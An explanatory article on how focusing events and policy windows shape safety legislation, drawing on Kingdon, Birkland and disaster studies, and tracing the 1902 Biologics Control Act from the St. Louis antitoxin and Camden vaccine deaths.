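# Focusing events, policy windows and pre-drafted bills in safety regulation

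## What are focusing events and policy windows?

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem. The public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time. A policy window is a short period in which a proposal is unusually likely to be adopted. Researchers use these two ideas to explain why a legislature can leave a safety problem alone for years and then act on it quickly, often after a disaster.

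American law on oil spills is a standard example. On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress had argued since the mid-1970s over a federal law on who should pay for such spills, and had deadlocked largely over whether it should override stricter state laws. Both chambers passed bills before the end of 1989, and President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. The spill broke the deadlock, as *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) argues, but legislators also had drafts from earlier Congresses to work from. A pre-drafted bill is legislative text written before the event that leads to all or part of it becoming law. How much of such a law comes from the disaster and how much from existing text matters when deciding whether to write one.

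### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which he based on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described policymaking as three processes, which he called streams, that run side by side and largely independently. He drew on the "garbage can" model of Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen (1972), which describes organisations where people with a favourite solution look for a problem to attach it to. Kingdon rejected the view that policymaking follows an orderly sequence in which politicians notice a problem, officials study the options and the politicians then pick the best one.

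In the problem stream, people in government come to see a condition as something they should act on. They learn of it from indicators such as death rates or prices, from feedback on existing programmes, and from focusing events. Officials can attend seriously to only a fraction of possible problems, so a worrying statistic may get little response until something dramatic happens. Even a dramatic event may not hold attention on a crowded agenda unless it reinforces a worry "already in the back of people's minds", according to *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016).

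Proposals come from the policy stream, which moves much more slowly. Kingdon pictured a community of specialists (congressional staff, agency planners, academics, analysts for interest groups) who try out ideas on one another for years. He compared their ideas to molecules in a "primeval soup", colliding and recombining until a few survive. According to a passage from the book on the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* page, specialists circulate papers, hold hearings, give speeches and introduce bills, then amend the proposals in response to criticism and float them again. Kingdon called this "softening up". It gets the specialists used to an idea and also changes the idea, since sponsors cut whatever the community will not accept.

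Proposals that survive tend to meet several criteria, which Cairney and Zahariadis list from Kingdon's book. Specialists must think the proposal would work in practice and fits their values. Its expected cost must be tolerable, and the public and elected politicians must be likely to accept it. A bill that has no chance of passing this year can therefore still be useful, because its sponsors can learn from the hearings who objects and what wording those people could accept.

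The politics stream consists of elections, the balance of parties, pressure from interest groups and what Kingdon called the "national mood", which is politicians' reading of public opinion. A proposal can be technically complete and still stall because a hostile party controls a legislative chamber. Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2022) add in *Travelling Far and Wide?* that at least one politician in a leadership position must also actively support the idea and be willing to assemble a majority for it.

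Major change becomes likely when someone joins a proposal to a problem at a moment when politics allows it to pass. Kingdon calls this coupling, and he calls the people who do it policy entrepreneurs. They may be legislators, officials, lobbyists or academics, and they invest time, money or reputation in getting a particular proposal adopted. Kingdon writes that they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". They need a solution ready because attention can jump to a new problem in a day, while a workable proposal takes years to develop. Cairney (2017) concludes in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that once attention has arrived, it is too late to produce a new solution. Policymakers may also be willing to keep attending to a problem only if they know that a solution exists.

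This theoretical case for having a bill ready is plausible, though the theory is loose. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 studies that applied Kingdon's framework in a meaningful way between 2000 and 2014, and complain that few went into much depth or stayed faithful to its original concepts. The concepts are so flexible that a researcher who already knows that a law passed can nearly always find three streams that met. A fairer test needs cases where researchers can date the proposal's text independently of the disaster and see which parts of it legislators kept.

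*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) explains that later scholars have also split coupling into two stages. During an agenda window, entrepreneurs attach a proposal to a problem and get government to consider it seriously. During a decision window, political leaders bargain for the votes to pass it. A 2024 revision of this model holds that the agenda window produces only a commitment to act, and that the proposal is finished later. If that is right, a bill that is ready on the day of a disaster may still change a great deal before the vote.

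### How windows open and close

Some policy windows open without warning. An accident, a scandal or a sudden shift in public mood can make a neglected proposal urgent within days. Others, called scheduled windows, open on dates known in advance. An election brings in new people, and some laws expire unless Congress renews them, so legislators must return to the subject even if nothing has gone wrong. In *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, Howlett (1998) tested Kingdon's theory on Canada. He compared how often members of parliament raised six issues, including acid rain and capital punishment, between 1977 and 1992 with the timing of elections, budget speeches and first ministers' conferences, and with crime rates and media coverage.

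Advocates can plan a draft around a scheduled window because they know roughly when they will need the text and which committee will handle it, though their opponents know this too. They cannot plan around the date of an accident, which may also expose a problem somewhat different from the one the draft addresses. The two kinds of window can overlap, for instance when a disaster happens a few years before a law on the same subject expires.

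The Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, drawing on a summary of Kingdon, lists the main reasons windows close: the problem appears to be fixed, people conclude that the effort is not making progress, the crisis passes, a key person leaves office, or no single proposal emerges for supporters of change to support together. A weak measure can close a window as effectively as a strong one, because both let politicians say they have dealt with the problem.

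Opponents can also help close a policy window by delaying. Anthony Downs described in 1972 how public concern tends to move from "alarmed discovery" of a problem to a sober recognition of what solving it would cost, after which interest declines. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, points out that advocates therefore want to move quickly and opponents slowly. Advocates try to link their proposal to the event while the alarm lasts. Opponents gain from delay because it gives the costs time to become the main subject of debate. A call for further study after a disaster may be sincere, and the proposal may need it, but the delay still helps close the window.

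### What counts as a focusing event

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" broadly, to cover disasters, powerful symbols and even policymakers' personal experiences. One of his examples was the CAT scanner, an expensive machine that came to symbolize rising medical costs. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, wanted a definition that would let him count events. His *After Disaster* (1997) examined earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and gave the term a narrower, five-part definition. The table applies each part to a sudden accident and a slow harm.

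| Birkland's condition | Exxon Valdez spill, 1989 | COVID-19 pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| The event is sudden | Yes: the ship ran aground in one night | No: infections spread over weeks and months, and experts had long expected a pandemic |
| It is relatively rare | Yes: no earlier tanker spill in US waters was as large | Yes, at that scale |
| It does harm, or reveals that harm is possible | Yes: oil fouled the coast and killed wildlife | Yes: millions of people died |
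| The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community of interest | Yes: Prince William Sound and its fishing towns | No: it reached almost every country |
| Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time | Yes: through television news | No: health officials followed the outbreak before most of the public did |

An event can qualify as a focusing event by revealing a possible future harm, so a near miss may count. The members of a "community of interest" can live far apart. For example, people who take the same medicine share a risk wherever they live.

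The last condition matters most politically. Agencies and companies often know about a hazard well before the public does, and they can use that time to keep the dispute among specialists or prepare an explanation. They lose that advantage when everyone finds out at the same time.

Whether COVID-19 counts as a focusing event depends on the definition. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of emerging diseases in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* from 1995 to 2020 and compared them with the number of cases in each outbreak. COVID-19 had a profound effect on the agendas of both Congress and the press, but they judged that it was not a focusing event. When they wrote, it had not led to much learning that policymakers could apply to similar hazards. Other scholars use the term more broadly. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, for example, treats the pandemic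 as a prime example of a focusing event. The narrower definition seems more useful for studying how disasters affect legislation, because a term that covers every large misfortune cannot distinguish a shock from a trend. That distinction is not always clear, though, and DeLeo and colleagues concede that the swine flu of 2009 and the Ebola epidemic of 2014 escalated so fast that they resembled sudden accidents.

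Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell on the day how much attention an event will get. In his own work, he looked for effects over the following two years. The word "potential" also prevents a circular argument. If an event counted as "focusing" only when a law followed, the claim that focusing events produce laws would be true by definition.

### Attention, laws and changed practice

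People who say that a disaster "changed everything" may mean that it drew attention, led to a new law, or changed what companies and officials do, and each of these can happen without the others.

Mass shootings in the United States show that public attention can rise without a new law following. According to Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, support for stricter gun laws can jump by as much as 20% after a mass shooting, but public interest generally fades within a month, much faster than Congress usually legislates. Policy can also change without a new law. In 2018, after public outrage over the separation of migrant children from their parents, President Trump ended the practice by executive order.

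A law passed after a disaster may change little. DeLeo and colleagues observe that many such laws just send more money to existing programmes without closely examining whether those programmes work. A law that does demand something new still needs implementation, the work of turning a statute into rules, staff, reviews and enforcement. The Oil Pollution Act required tankers to have double hulls but gave shipowners until 2015 to retire the last single-hulled ships, 25 years after public attention had faded.

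### How a bill passes Congress

Opponents can stop a bill at many points in the United States Congress. After a member of the House of Representatives or the Senate introduces a bill, it goes to a committee that handles the subject. The committee's chair decides whether to hold hearings. Most bills end there, without a vote. If the chair takes up a bill, members amend its text in a session called markup and then vote on whether to send it to the full chamber, which must find time to consider it.

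In the House, the majority party's leaders largely control that time, and a simple majority can pass the bill. Passing it is harder in the Senate, where members can hold up a bill by prolonging debate, a tactic called the filibuster. The Senate had no rule for cutting off such a debate until 1917, and since 1975 ending one has normally taken 60 of the 100 votes.

Both chambers must then approve identical text. When their versions differ, they can pass amendments back and forth or appoint a conference committee, a group of members from each chamber who negotiate a single version. Provisions that passed one chamber can disappear at this stage with little public notice. The president may sign or veto the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A bill still unfinished when a two-year Congress ends lapses, and its sponsor must reintroduce it in the next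 one. A bill that has "stalled for years" is therefore usually a series of bills, whose text may have changed each time.

A disaster can give a committee chair a reason to schedule a hearing and make a public vote against the bill embarrassing, but it removes none of these obstacles. Opponents who are afraid to vote no can still weaken the text in markup or in conference. American procedure also often lets supporters attach a proposal to another bill that is already moving, and Cairney and Zahariadis describe advocates rushing to do this whenever major legislation looks likely to pass.

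### Drugs and premarket review

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the federal agency that regulates medicines in the United States. Its strongest tool is premarket review, which bars a company from selling a product until the agency has examined evidence about it. This gives the FDA gatekeeping power, meaning it can keep a product off the market. Congress built American drug regulation in stages, and its laws of 1902, 1938, 1962 and 2007 each followed a drug disaster.

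## When does a disaster lead to a new law, and when does it not?

The Exxon Valdez spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock over oil spill law. Ten years earlier, the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had also received heavy news coverage, but Congress passed no law of similar importance. Both events were sudden and alarming, so something else must explain the different outcomes.

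Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain why some disasters lead to new laws and others don't. He used news coverage and congressional testimony to trace what happened to each subject after a disaster. Testimony records who spoke and what they wanted, so a researcher can tell hearings about new rules from hearings about relief money. Birkland concluded that different types of disaster lead to different kinds of politics.

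### Four types of disaster

Earthquakes and hurricanes are useful to compare because no company causes either. In a 1998 article, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland found that debate about earthquakes centred on reducing future damage, while debate about hurricanes centred on disaster relief. According to Mowl's *Disaster Politics and Agenda Setting* (2005), a short course paper that summarises the article, Birkland attributed this difference to earthquake specialists forming a broader and more united coalition. Legislation followed a similar pattern. In 1977, Congress set up a national programme to reduce earthquake risk, but it did not create one for windstorms until 2004.

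The article also explains why sudden events tend to help people who want change. More attention to a problem mostly brings more criticism of existing policy, and advocacy groups can recruit members and organise protests before the policy's defenders have prepared a reply.

After the Exxon Valdez ran aground, Exxon first blamed ice floes, which would have made the spill an act of God. Its critics replied that the company had let an incompetent captain command the ship. Exxon then blamed the captain and argued that it was not responsible for his actions. Mowl, drawing on work by Birkland and Nath, attributes the policy changes that followed largely to images of oiled birds and beaches, which made it hard to present the spill as bad luck.

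Oil spill legislation also had the advantage that Congress already knew the points in dispute. Frustrated supporters of a federal law had long predicted that only a catastrophe would break the deadlock. After one occurred, the House voted on eight spill measures in one day. Most of the votes were close, but the full bill passed 375 to 5. Members still disagreed about the details, but almost none wanted to be on record against an oil spill bill.

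Three Mile Island was different in most of these respects. On 28 March 1979 a reactor there lost cooling water and part of its core melted, but the plant released little radiation. Television crews had no damage to film, and experts had to describe the harm in terms of probabilities and complicated technical failures. Nuclear power was already highly polarised, and its committed opponents and defenders could each fit the accident into what they believed. Birkland's book describes the results as "less concrete".

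That judgement is more accurate for legislation than for practice. After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, changed its requirements for operator training and emergency planning. It also expanded a programme, authorised in 1977, that now keeps at least two inspectors at every plant. The commission could do much of this with powers it already had. When a regulator has enough authority, the lack of a new law is weak evidence that a disaster changed nothing.

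### The conditions for a law

Birkland's comparisons point to four conditions that make a law more likely: organised groups that want change, visible harm, someone to blame, and a remedy that legislators can adopt.

Organised groups make a new law more likely after a disaster if they mostly want the same thing. When a subject is already bitterly contested, a disaster mobilises both sides. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of school shootings, after which advocates flood the debate with their own accounts of the problem, partly to crowd out their opponents, and the extra attention often doesn't change policy.

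Blame can also help or hinder reform, because it puts pressure on politicians to act but gives officials a reason to defend what they did. Britain reformed its flood policy substantially after the floods of 2007, despite widespread public criticism of the government. After the 2011 floods in Brisbane, Australia, the media treated the disaster as a story of failure, and few long-term measures followed.

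Remedies vary in how closely they match the event. A law on liability for oil spills directly addresses an oil spill. A near-meltdown could justify better training, higher liability limits or closing every reactor in the country, and people who agree that something must be done may disagree about what.

The oil spill case had all four conditions at once, so we cannot determine from a comparison of four types of disaster which condition led to the law, or whether a law needs all four.

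### What members of Congress did with their votes

In *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?* (2007), the economist Matthew Kahn tested whether disasters change how legislators vote. He studied Love Canal (a neighbourhood in New York State built beside buried chemical waste), Three Mile Island, the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, the 1986 Chernobyl reactor explosion, and the Exxon Valdez. His data covered 380 environmental votes in the House of Representatives between 1973 and 2002, including 15 on measures tied to one of the disasters. He had each member's votes over many years, so he could compare how the same person voted on disaster measures and on other environmental measures in the same year.

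Congress paid attention to disasters. Three Mile Island, for example, came up 52 times in hearings in 1979 and 1980, though only three times in 1987 and 1988. But members were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the environmentalist side on a measure tied to a disaster than on other environmental measures. They were also about 2 points more likely to miss the vote, when the usual absence rate was roughly 10%. Some may have stayed away to avoid offending either their voters or an industry.

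Kahn thinks the explanation lies in which bills reached the floor. The typical sponsor of a disaster bill had taken the environmentalist side in 73% of votes over the whole period, compared with 57% for sponsors of other bills. Strong environmentalists apparently saw an opportunity to propose stricter bills. When Kahn controlled for the sponsor's record, the negative effect shrank to less than one point and was no longer statistically significant. His explanation is plausible but remains an inference, because he could not measure how strict each bill was. Advocates who expect a disaster to sway every vote may write a bill that their colleagues will not support.

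The average also leaves out large differences between the five events. Support was 15 points higher than usual for measures tied to Love Canal, which led to the Superfund law of 1980 on cleaning up hazardous waste. It was 27 points lower for those tied to Chernobyl, where opponents could easily reply that American reactors had a different design from the Soviet one. Distance alone does not explain the low support, because Bhopal was also a foreign disaster and it led to an American law requiring factories to report their chemical emissions.

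Kahn compared House votes on nuclear liability from before and after both reactor accidents. In 1975 the House rejected a proposal to remove the limit on what the industry would have to pay after an accident, and in 1987 it voted on raising the limit. Among members who took part in both votes, 25 moved from supporting higher liability to opposing it, and five moved the other way. The proposals were not identical, but the votes show no sign that the accidents increased support for higher liability among these members.

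### Windows that did not open by themselves

Hurricane Hugo hit South Carolina in September 1989, and the Loma Prieta earthquake shook the San Francisco Bay Area less than a month later. Both places had regional planning bodies that could have used the disasters to change where and how people built. The Bay Area had a hand-picked commission of community leaders, and the South Carolina coast had a council of local governments and a special-purpose planning organisation.

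Neither disaster transformed the agenda or mission of any of the three organisations. Even when an opportunity arose, it did not guarantee that the organisation would adopt a relevant policy. To use an opportunity, a planning body needed at least a broad understanding of how to manage hazards, enough institutional strength and flexibility to act, and an effective policy entrepreneur in the right position. Three organisations are a small sample, and none was a legislature, but they are useful cases because they were close to a severe disaster, had some responsibility for the problem and largely carried on as before.

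DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that a single disaster tends not to open a policy window, and that experience with a problem builds up over several events. This may apply even to the Exxon Valdez spill. While Congress was still working on the oil spill bill, tankers spilled oil off California in February 1990 and off Texas in June, which kept the subject in the news.

### A slow disaster that lasted for years

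Congress acted quickly on COVID-19, even though DeLeo and colleagues judged that the pandemic did not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event. They counted eleven federal laws between March and August 2020. The first provided $8.3 billion in emergency funding and took two days from introduction to signature. The CARES Act followed three weeks later with $2 trillion in economic relief.

Nearly all of this legislation paid for relief, testing or care, or relaxed the rules of existing programmes. Congress did learn as it went along. After small businesses complained, it changed the terms of a loan programme it had created a few months earlier. Judged by the number of laws passed, this would be one of the most productive policy windows in American history, but none of the eleven laws tried to prevent another pandemic.

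DeLeo and colleagues then proposed sorting events by how fast the harm builds up and how long it lasts.

| Speed and duration | Example | What they expect from policymakers |
|---|---|---|
| Slow and short | Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s | Little attention outside the affected area |
| Slow and long | Avian influenza | Time to prepare, for example by revising liability law for vaccines |
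| Fast and short | SARS in 2003; most natural disasters | A burst of attention that soon fades, with limited learning |
| Fast and long | COVID-19 | Several windows, which legislators use mainly for relief |

The paper bases this way of organising cases on nine months of pandemic data, and stresses that neither speed nor duration is enough to change policy. The third row matters most for safety law. If attention fades before legislators can learn much, they need a proposal that already exists, as Kingdon argued and as the Oil Pollution Act illustrates.

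### What larger studies find

Recent studies that look beyond single cases have found little evidence that disasters produce reform. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) compared 85 countries whose governments had scored their own progress, from 1 to 5, on 22 activities for reducing disaster risk. They found no association between how much these scores changed from 2007–2011 to 2011–2015 and whether disasters had been unusually frequent or severe by each country's own standards.

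Disaster-preparedness scores did not rise more in countries hit harder by disasters. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative for deaths, people affected, economic losses and the number of events. Chile and Japan both suffered losses far above their long-term averages. Chile reported one of the largest improvements of any country, while Japan reported none, even though its disasters included the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear accident. However, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012, so general preparedness scores can miss an important reform.

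Research on climate policy has produced similar results. In *Extreme weather and climate policy*, Rowan found that neither temperature shocks nor natural disasters led to reforms to cut emissions, in samples covering 1990 to 2018. In *There is little evidence extreme weather events spur political action*, Wappenhans, Valentim and colleagues (2024) found no change in how much attention politicians in nine European countries paid to environmental policy after extreme weather. Galanis (2026) calls the gap between disasters' effects on public beliefs and their effects on policy the "attention–policy translation failure".

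These findings may not apply directly to product safety, because a rule on testing medicines can directly help prevent the next poisoning, whereas cutting emissions in one country does little to prevent the next flood there. Still, the studies show that a disaster's severity alone is a poor predictor of reform.

### The disasters that no law followed

By contrast, Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti (2026) reviewed 86 studies of crises in *Unpacking the multidimensional relationship between crisis and policy change*, and 85% of the studies reported a change in policy outputs, meaning new policy instruments or adjustments to old ones. They had searched for articles that mentioned "crisis" together with "policy change" or "policymaking", which suited their aim of examining how scholars explain the connection. But the 85% is a poor guide to how often crises lead to change, because a crisis after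 which nothing happened is less likely to attract an article about policy change.

A list of laws that followed disasters leaves out the disasters that no law followed. This causes selection bias, where the way a researcher picks cases distorts the answer. *Silver Linings*, for instance, studies the Torrey Canyon, Santa Barbara and Exxon Valdez oil spills, which Matejova selected from the most impactful in recent history. These cases can show how a spill leads to new institutions, but not how often spills do so.

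The same bias affects claims about having a bill ready. Even if most laws passed after disasters came from existing bills, that doesn't show that drafting early helps, because it leaves out the disasters where a bill was ready and no law followed. Suppose that Congress passes a law after 10 of 100 disasters, and eight of those ten laws came from existing bills. If advocates had bills ready for 80 of the 100 disasters, then laws followed 8 of the 80 disasters with a bill and 2 of the 20 without one. That is 10% in each group, so the bills made no difference. If advocates had bills ready for only 20 disasters, the rates would be 40% with a bill and 2.5% without.

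Historians can use the drug laws of 1902, 1938, 1962 and 2007 to find out which provisions existed before a disaster and which ones legislators added afterwards. They cannot use these laws to calculate how often disasters lead to new laws, because the list leaves out disasters that no law followed.

A fair test would start with a list of disasters, chosen by a fixed definition before anyone looked at what Congress did next. It would include near misses and set a deadline for counting a law as a response. It would also compare these periods with ordinary years, because policy changes without disasters too. In the study by Nohrstedt and colleagues, 63 of the 85 countries reported improvement, so a researcher who picked almost any disaster would probably have found improvement afterwards.

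For each disaster, the researcher would then record whether a bill already existed and how much of its text became law. Only comparing the wording can show whether a law came from an earlier draft, because dates of introduction can be misleading. The CARES Act's official date of introduction is January 2019, a year before the first American case of COVID-19, because the Senate took an unrelated House bill on health insurance taxes and replaced its contents.

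Advocates tend to draft bills on subjects where specialists already agree on a remedy and some legislators are already interested, and those subjects might produce laws after a disaster even without a bill waiting. Comparing similar disasters in the same field, some with a bill waiting and some without, would be the best available test, but there may be too few of them to show firmly whether having a bill ready makes a law more likely.

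## How did contaminated vaccines and antitoxin lead to the Biologics Control Act of 1902?

The Biologics Control Act of 1902 was the first American law to stop companies from selling a class of medicines without a federal licence. It covered biologics, such as vaccines and serums, which are medicines made from living things. Congress passed it about eight months after children treated with two of these products died of tetanus in St. Louis, Missouri, and Camden, New Jersey. People had talked about regulating biologics before then, but according to *Biologics Centennial* (Junod, 2002), "nothing lay on the table but talk". The act shows that a law can pass within months when a policy window opens on a subject that legislators have not spent years fighting over.

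### The deaths in St. Louis

Diphtheria, a throat infection that could suffocate its victims, killed many children in the 1890s. Manufacturers made an antitoxin by injecting a horse with rising doses of diphtheria toxin until its blood contained substances that neutralised the toxin, then drawing blood and bottling the serum. In Paris hospitals, the treatment cut the death rate among diphtheria patients from 52% to 25%, according to Parascandola's *The Public Health Service and the Control of Biologics*.

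St. Louis made its own antitoxin and gave it to doctors free. A part-time bacteriologist, Amand Ravold, ran the work with the help of a janitor, Henry Taylor, and kept the horses used to produce it at the city poorhouse. One of them, Jim, was a retired milk-wagon horse, according to the FDA's *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products*. Ravold bled Jim on 30 September 1901. Two days later the horse fell ill with tetanus, and its keepers killed it.

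On 26 October a doctor told the city health department that two of his patients had developed tetanus after receiving antitoxin. By 7 November, 13 children had died, including three sisters aged five, seven and ten. The department recalled the remaining bottles, and the Board of Health decided that the city would stop making antitoxin.

Investigators first suspected the wrong batch. *Tetanus tainted (horse blood) diphtheria antitoxin, St Louis, MO* reprints a newspaper report from that November, which traced the deaths to blood drawn on 24 August, when Jim seemed healthy. That would have meant Jim had carried tetanus for more than five weeks without anyone noticing. Ross DeHovitz's 2014 history of the incident, quoted on the same page, describes how the city's inquiry found the mistake. Taylor at first testified that he and Ravold had thrown away the serum from 30 September. After the chief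 of detectives questioned him in private, he said he had released some of it because he thought it was safe and the August supply had run out. The bottles carried the date of an earlier bleeding, and nobody had tested the serum on guinea pigs.

On 13 February 1902 the inquiry found that the September serum had killed all 13 children. It concluded that Taylor had not fully understood the danger, but that Ravold had understood it and negligently failed to make sure the serum was destroyed. Both men were to lose their jobs.

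The deaths frightened people far from St. Louis. In Chicago, diphtheria deaths rose by a third in November 1901 as parents refused antitoxin for their children.

### The dispute over Camden

A smallpox epidemic was spreading across the United States that autumn, and producers rushed to meet demand for vaccine. They made it by infecting calves with a milder related virus and collecting material from the sores. Tetanus bacteria are common in soil and manure, so a dirty stable could easily contaminate the vaccine.

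In Camden, people began to develop tetanus soon after vaccination. Junod reports nine deaths there, but Robert Willson, a doctor who analysed the cases in 1902, counted eleven, plus eight more in the Philadelphia area. St. Louis and Camden together had 22 or 24 deaths, depending on which Camden figure is right.

Camden's Board of Health examined the vaccine and found no contamination. It decided that tetanus had entered through the vaccination sores after the scabs fell off or people rubbed them off. Tetanus can infect any open wound, so this was a reasonable explanation for a single case, but it was less convincing for an outbreak. Joseph McFarland, who studied 95 cases of tetanus after vaccination, wrote that the number in 1901 was out of all proportion to earlier experience.

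Suspicion fell on the H. K. Mulford Company of Philadelphia, which had made almost all of the vaccine. This alone proves little, because people in Camden who stayed healthy may also have received Mulford's vaccine. In February 1902 Milton Rosenau, director of the federal government's Hygienic Laboratory, reported "immense numbers of bacteria" in vaccines from various manufacturers. His tests showed that producers were careless, but not that the doses used in Camden had contained tetanus. Junod and some other later accounts state as fact that contaminated vaccine killed the Camden children, which is probably true but was not proved at the time.

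### A text borrowed from Europe

The Hygienic Laboratory belonged to the Marine Hospital Service, a branch of the Treasury Department that had begun by caring for merchant sailors and was becoming a national health agency. On 17 January 1902 the Service published *Government control of therapeutic serums, vaccine, etc* by H. D. Geddings, the laboratory's acting director. Geddings wrote that it would be impracticable and possibly undesirable for the government to make serums and vaccines itself, but that inspecting commercial producers might do some good. He included translations of European laws on the subject.

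The act that the U.S. Congress (1902) passed less than six months later closely resembles two of them.

| | French law, 1895 | Italian law, 1899 | American act, 1902 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | "Attenuated viruses, therapeutic serums, modified toxins, and analogous products", but not smallpox vaccine | Vaccine, virus, therapeutic serums, toxins, antitoxins and "other similar preparations" | "Virus, therapeutic serum, toxin, antitoxin, or analogous product" |
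| Permission | Temporary licence that the government could revoke | Consent of the interior minister | Licence that the Treasury Secretary could suspend or revoke |
| Checks | Inspection by a government commission | Test of the product by a government-appointed scientist | Inspection of the place of manufacture |
| Label | Place and date of manufacture | Left to later rules | Product name, maker, licence number and expiry date |

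Congress had no pre-drafted bill of its own, but its drafters could copy laws already in force, which helps explain how they produced a text so quickly. They left out any requirement to test the product itself. Italy required such a test, and in Germany a state institute tested diphtheria antitoxin for strength and germs before approving it for sale.

### From bill to law in three months

Senator John Spooner of Wisconsin introduced the bill on 4 April 1902, and a member of the House introduced an identical one the next day. Both went to the committees for the District of Columbia, although the bill regulated trade nationwide. The committees held no hearings, and both chambers passed the bill in the last days of the session in June without a floor debate or a recorded vote.

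Historians disagree about who was responsible for the act. Parascandola credits the Medical Society of the District of Columbia, working with the Hygienic Laboratory. Junod also gives the Society the initiative, but adds that Congress did not consult the Service before passing the act. The Service's annual report for 1902 partly reconciles these accounts. According to the report, the Service had been considering a bill for some time and had freely advised the Society's representatives, but Congress never formally asked for the Service's opinion. The Service's own papers on the bill are missing from the archives, so nobody can say with confidence who wrote the first draft.

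The Society endorsed the bill on 16 April, after its introduction, and asked for one significant change. Spooner's text let the Treasury Secretary make the rules on the advice of the head of the Service. The Society wanted a board to make them, arguing that American government should keep legislative and executive functions separate. In the final act, the surgeons general of the Army, the Navy and the Marine Hospital Service wrote the rules, subject to the Secretary's approval. Congress also dropped from the bill a ban on using expired biologics, which could have exposed doctors to prosecution.

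The historian Jonathan Liebenau concluded that the act was an initiative of the large manufacturers. They had a strong reason to want federal regulation. City health departments had made antitoxin before private firms did, and some still competed with them. After the deaths, Massachusetts was moving towards making its own smallpox vaccine and giving it away. A federal licence offered the firms a way to restore public confidence without losing their business to the states. J. W. Kerr, an official of the Service, told manufacturers in 1917 that governments would have made biologics themselves if regulation had failed.

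Parke, Davis & Company of Detroit, one of the largest producers, wrote to the Service a few weeks after the signing that "the regulations cannot be too stringent for us". Strict rules would reassure customers and burden smaller competitors, and the letter doesn't show which mattered more to the company. The company also had an ally in Senator James McMillan of Michigan, who chaired the Senate's District of Columbia committee. In 1899 he had taken its side against the Agriculture Department's free animal medicines. He wrote that the department "should no more distribute serum than it should distribute pitch-forks".

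Spooner was one of four senators who largely controlled the chamber and were generally hostile to regulating business. For years they held up a broader food and drug bill that some industries opposed. They seem unlikely to have hurried the biologics bill through unless the affected companies wanted it, but the evidence for a deal is circumstantial, since no surviving letter shows a manufacturer asking for the bill.

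### What the act required

The act barred anyone from selling a biologic in the District of Columbia, or sending one across a state or national border for sale, unless it came from a licensed establishment. Treasury officers could inspect these establishments during reasonable hours. Each package had to carry the product's name, the maker's name, address and licence number, and a date after which the contents might no longer work. Anyone who broke the law faced a fine of up to $500, up to a year in prison, or both.

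Under the act, a firm needed a licence to make its product, which gave the government gatekeeping power, but the firm did not have to submit evidence that the product was safe or that it worked. *History of Federal Regulation*, a critical account of American drug law, therefore overstates the act's reach when it says that every biological drug required premarket approval. Junod notes that Congress did not provide for licensing products as well as establishments until 1944.

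The act would not have applied to the antitoxin that killed the children in St. Louis, because the city made that serum in Missouri and gave it away there. The act covered only sales in Washington, D.C., and trade across state or national borders, probably because Congress had limited power over business within a single state. It would have covered the Mulford vaccine used in Camden, which came into New Jersey from Pennsylvania, though the cause of the outbreak there was in dispute.

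### Public outcry or quiet agreement?

The St. Louis deaths fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event. Newspapers across the country followed them for weeks, and by November the *New York Times* was calling for closer inspection of commercial producers. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* advocated legislation, if necessary, to stop the sale of untested antitoxin.

The bill attracted much less attention. The *New York Times* supported it in April, but called it "a dangerous expansion of Federal authority". President Theodore Roosevelt signed it on 1 July 1902 without comment or publicity, according to Junod. That October, a conference of state and provincial health boards was still calling for close government supervision of vaccine makers. The conference's published report suggests that delegates who heard the head of the Service mention the act thought it was only a bill.

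Publicity about the children's deaths probably did build pressure for a law, as Parascandola writes. Public alarm gave manufacturers a reason to accept regulation and health officials a reason to offer it. But a small group of officials, doctors and senators, probably with the larger firms, settled the law's terms among themselves. The Medical Society's statement supporting the bill mentioned St. Louis but not Camden. The omission spared commercial producers some embarrassment, though the Society may also have preferred to cite the case whose cause was clear.

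Advocates in 1902 had to do little of what Kingdon calls "softening up", because the industry best placed to block the bill had more to fear from government production than from inspection. But because the bill passed quickly, without hearings or opponents, nobody had to explain in public what the licensing rules could cover or whether a licensed medicine had to work.

### Filling the gaps

The act's ban on unlicensed sales was to begin six months after the first regulations came out. The regulations took effect on 21 August 1903, nearly fourteen months after the act was signed. They dealt mainly with the procedures for licence applications, inspections, suspensions and revocations.

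The Hygienic Laboratory inspected the establishments and recommended which should receive licences. The head of the Service, Walter Wyman, reported in 1903 that inspectors had visited ten plants and at first recommended refusing licences to four. Two of the four fixed their faults and had a second inspection. Several other producers closed down without letting the inspectors in. The laboratory also bought licensed products on the open market and tested them for purity and strength. A manufacturer whose product failed had 15 days to fix the problem before its licence was at risk.

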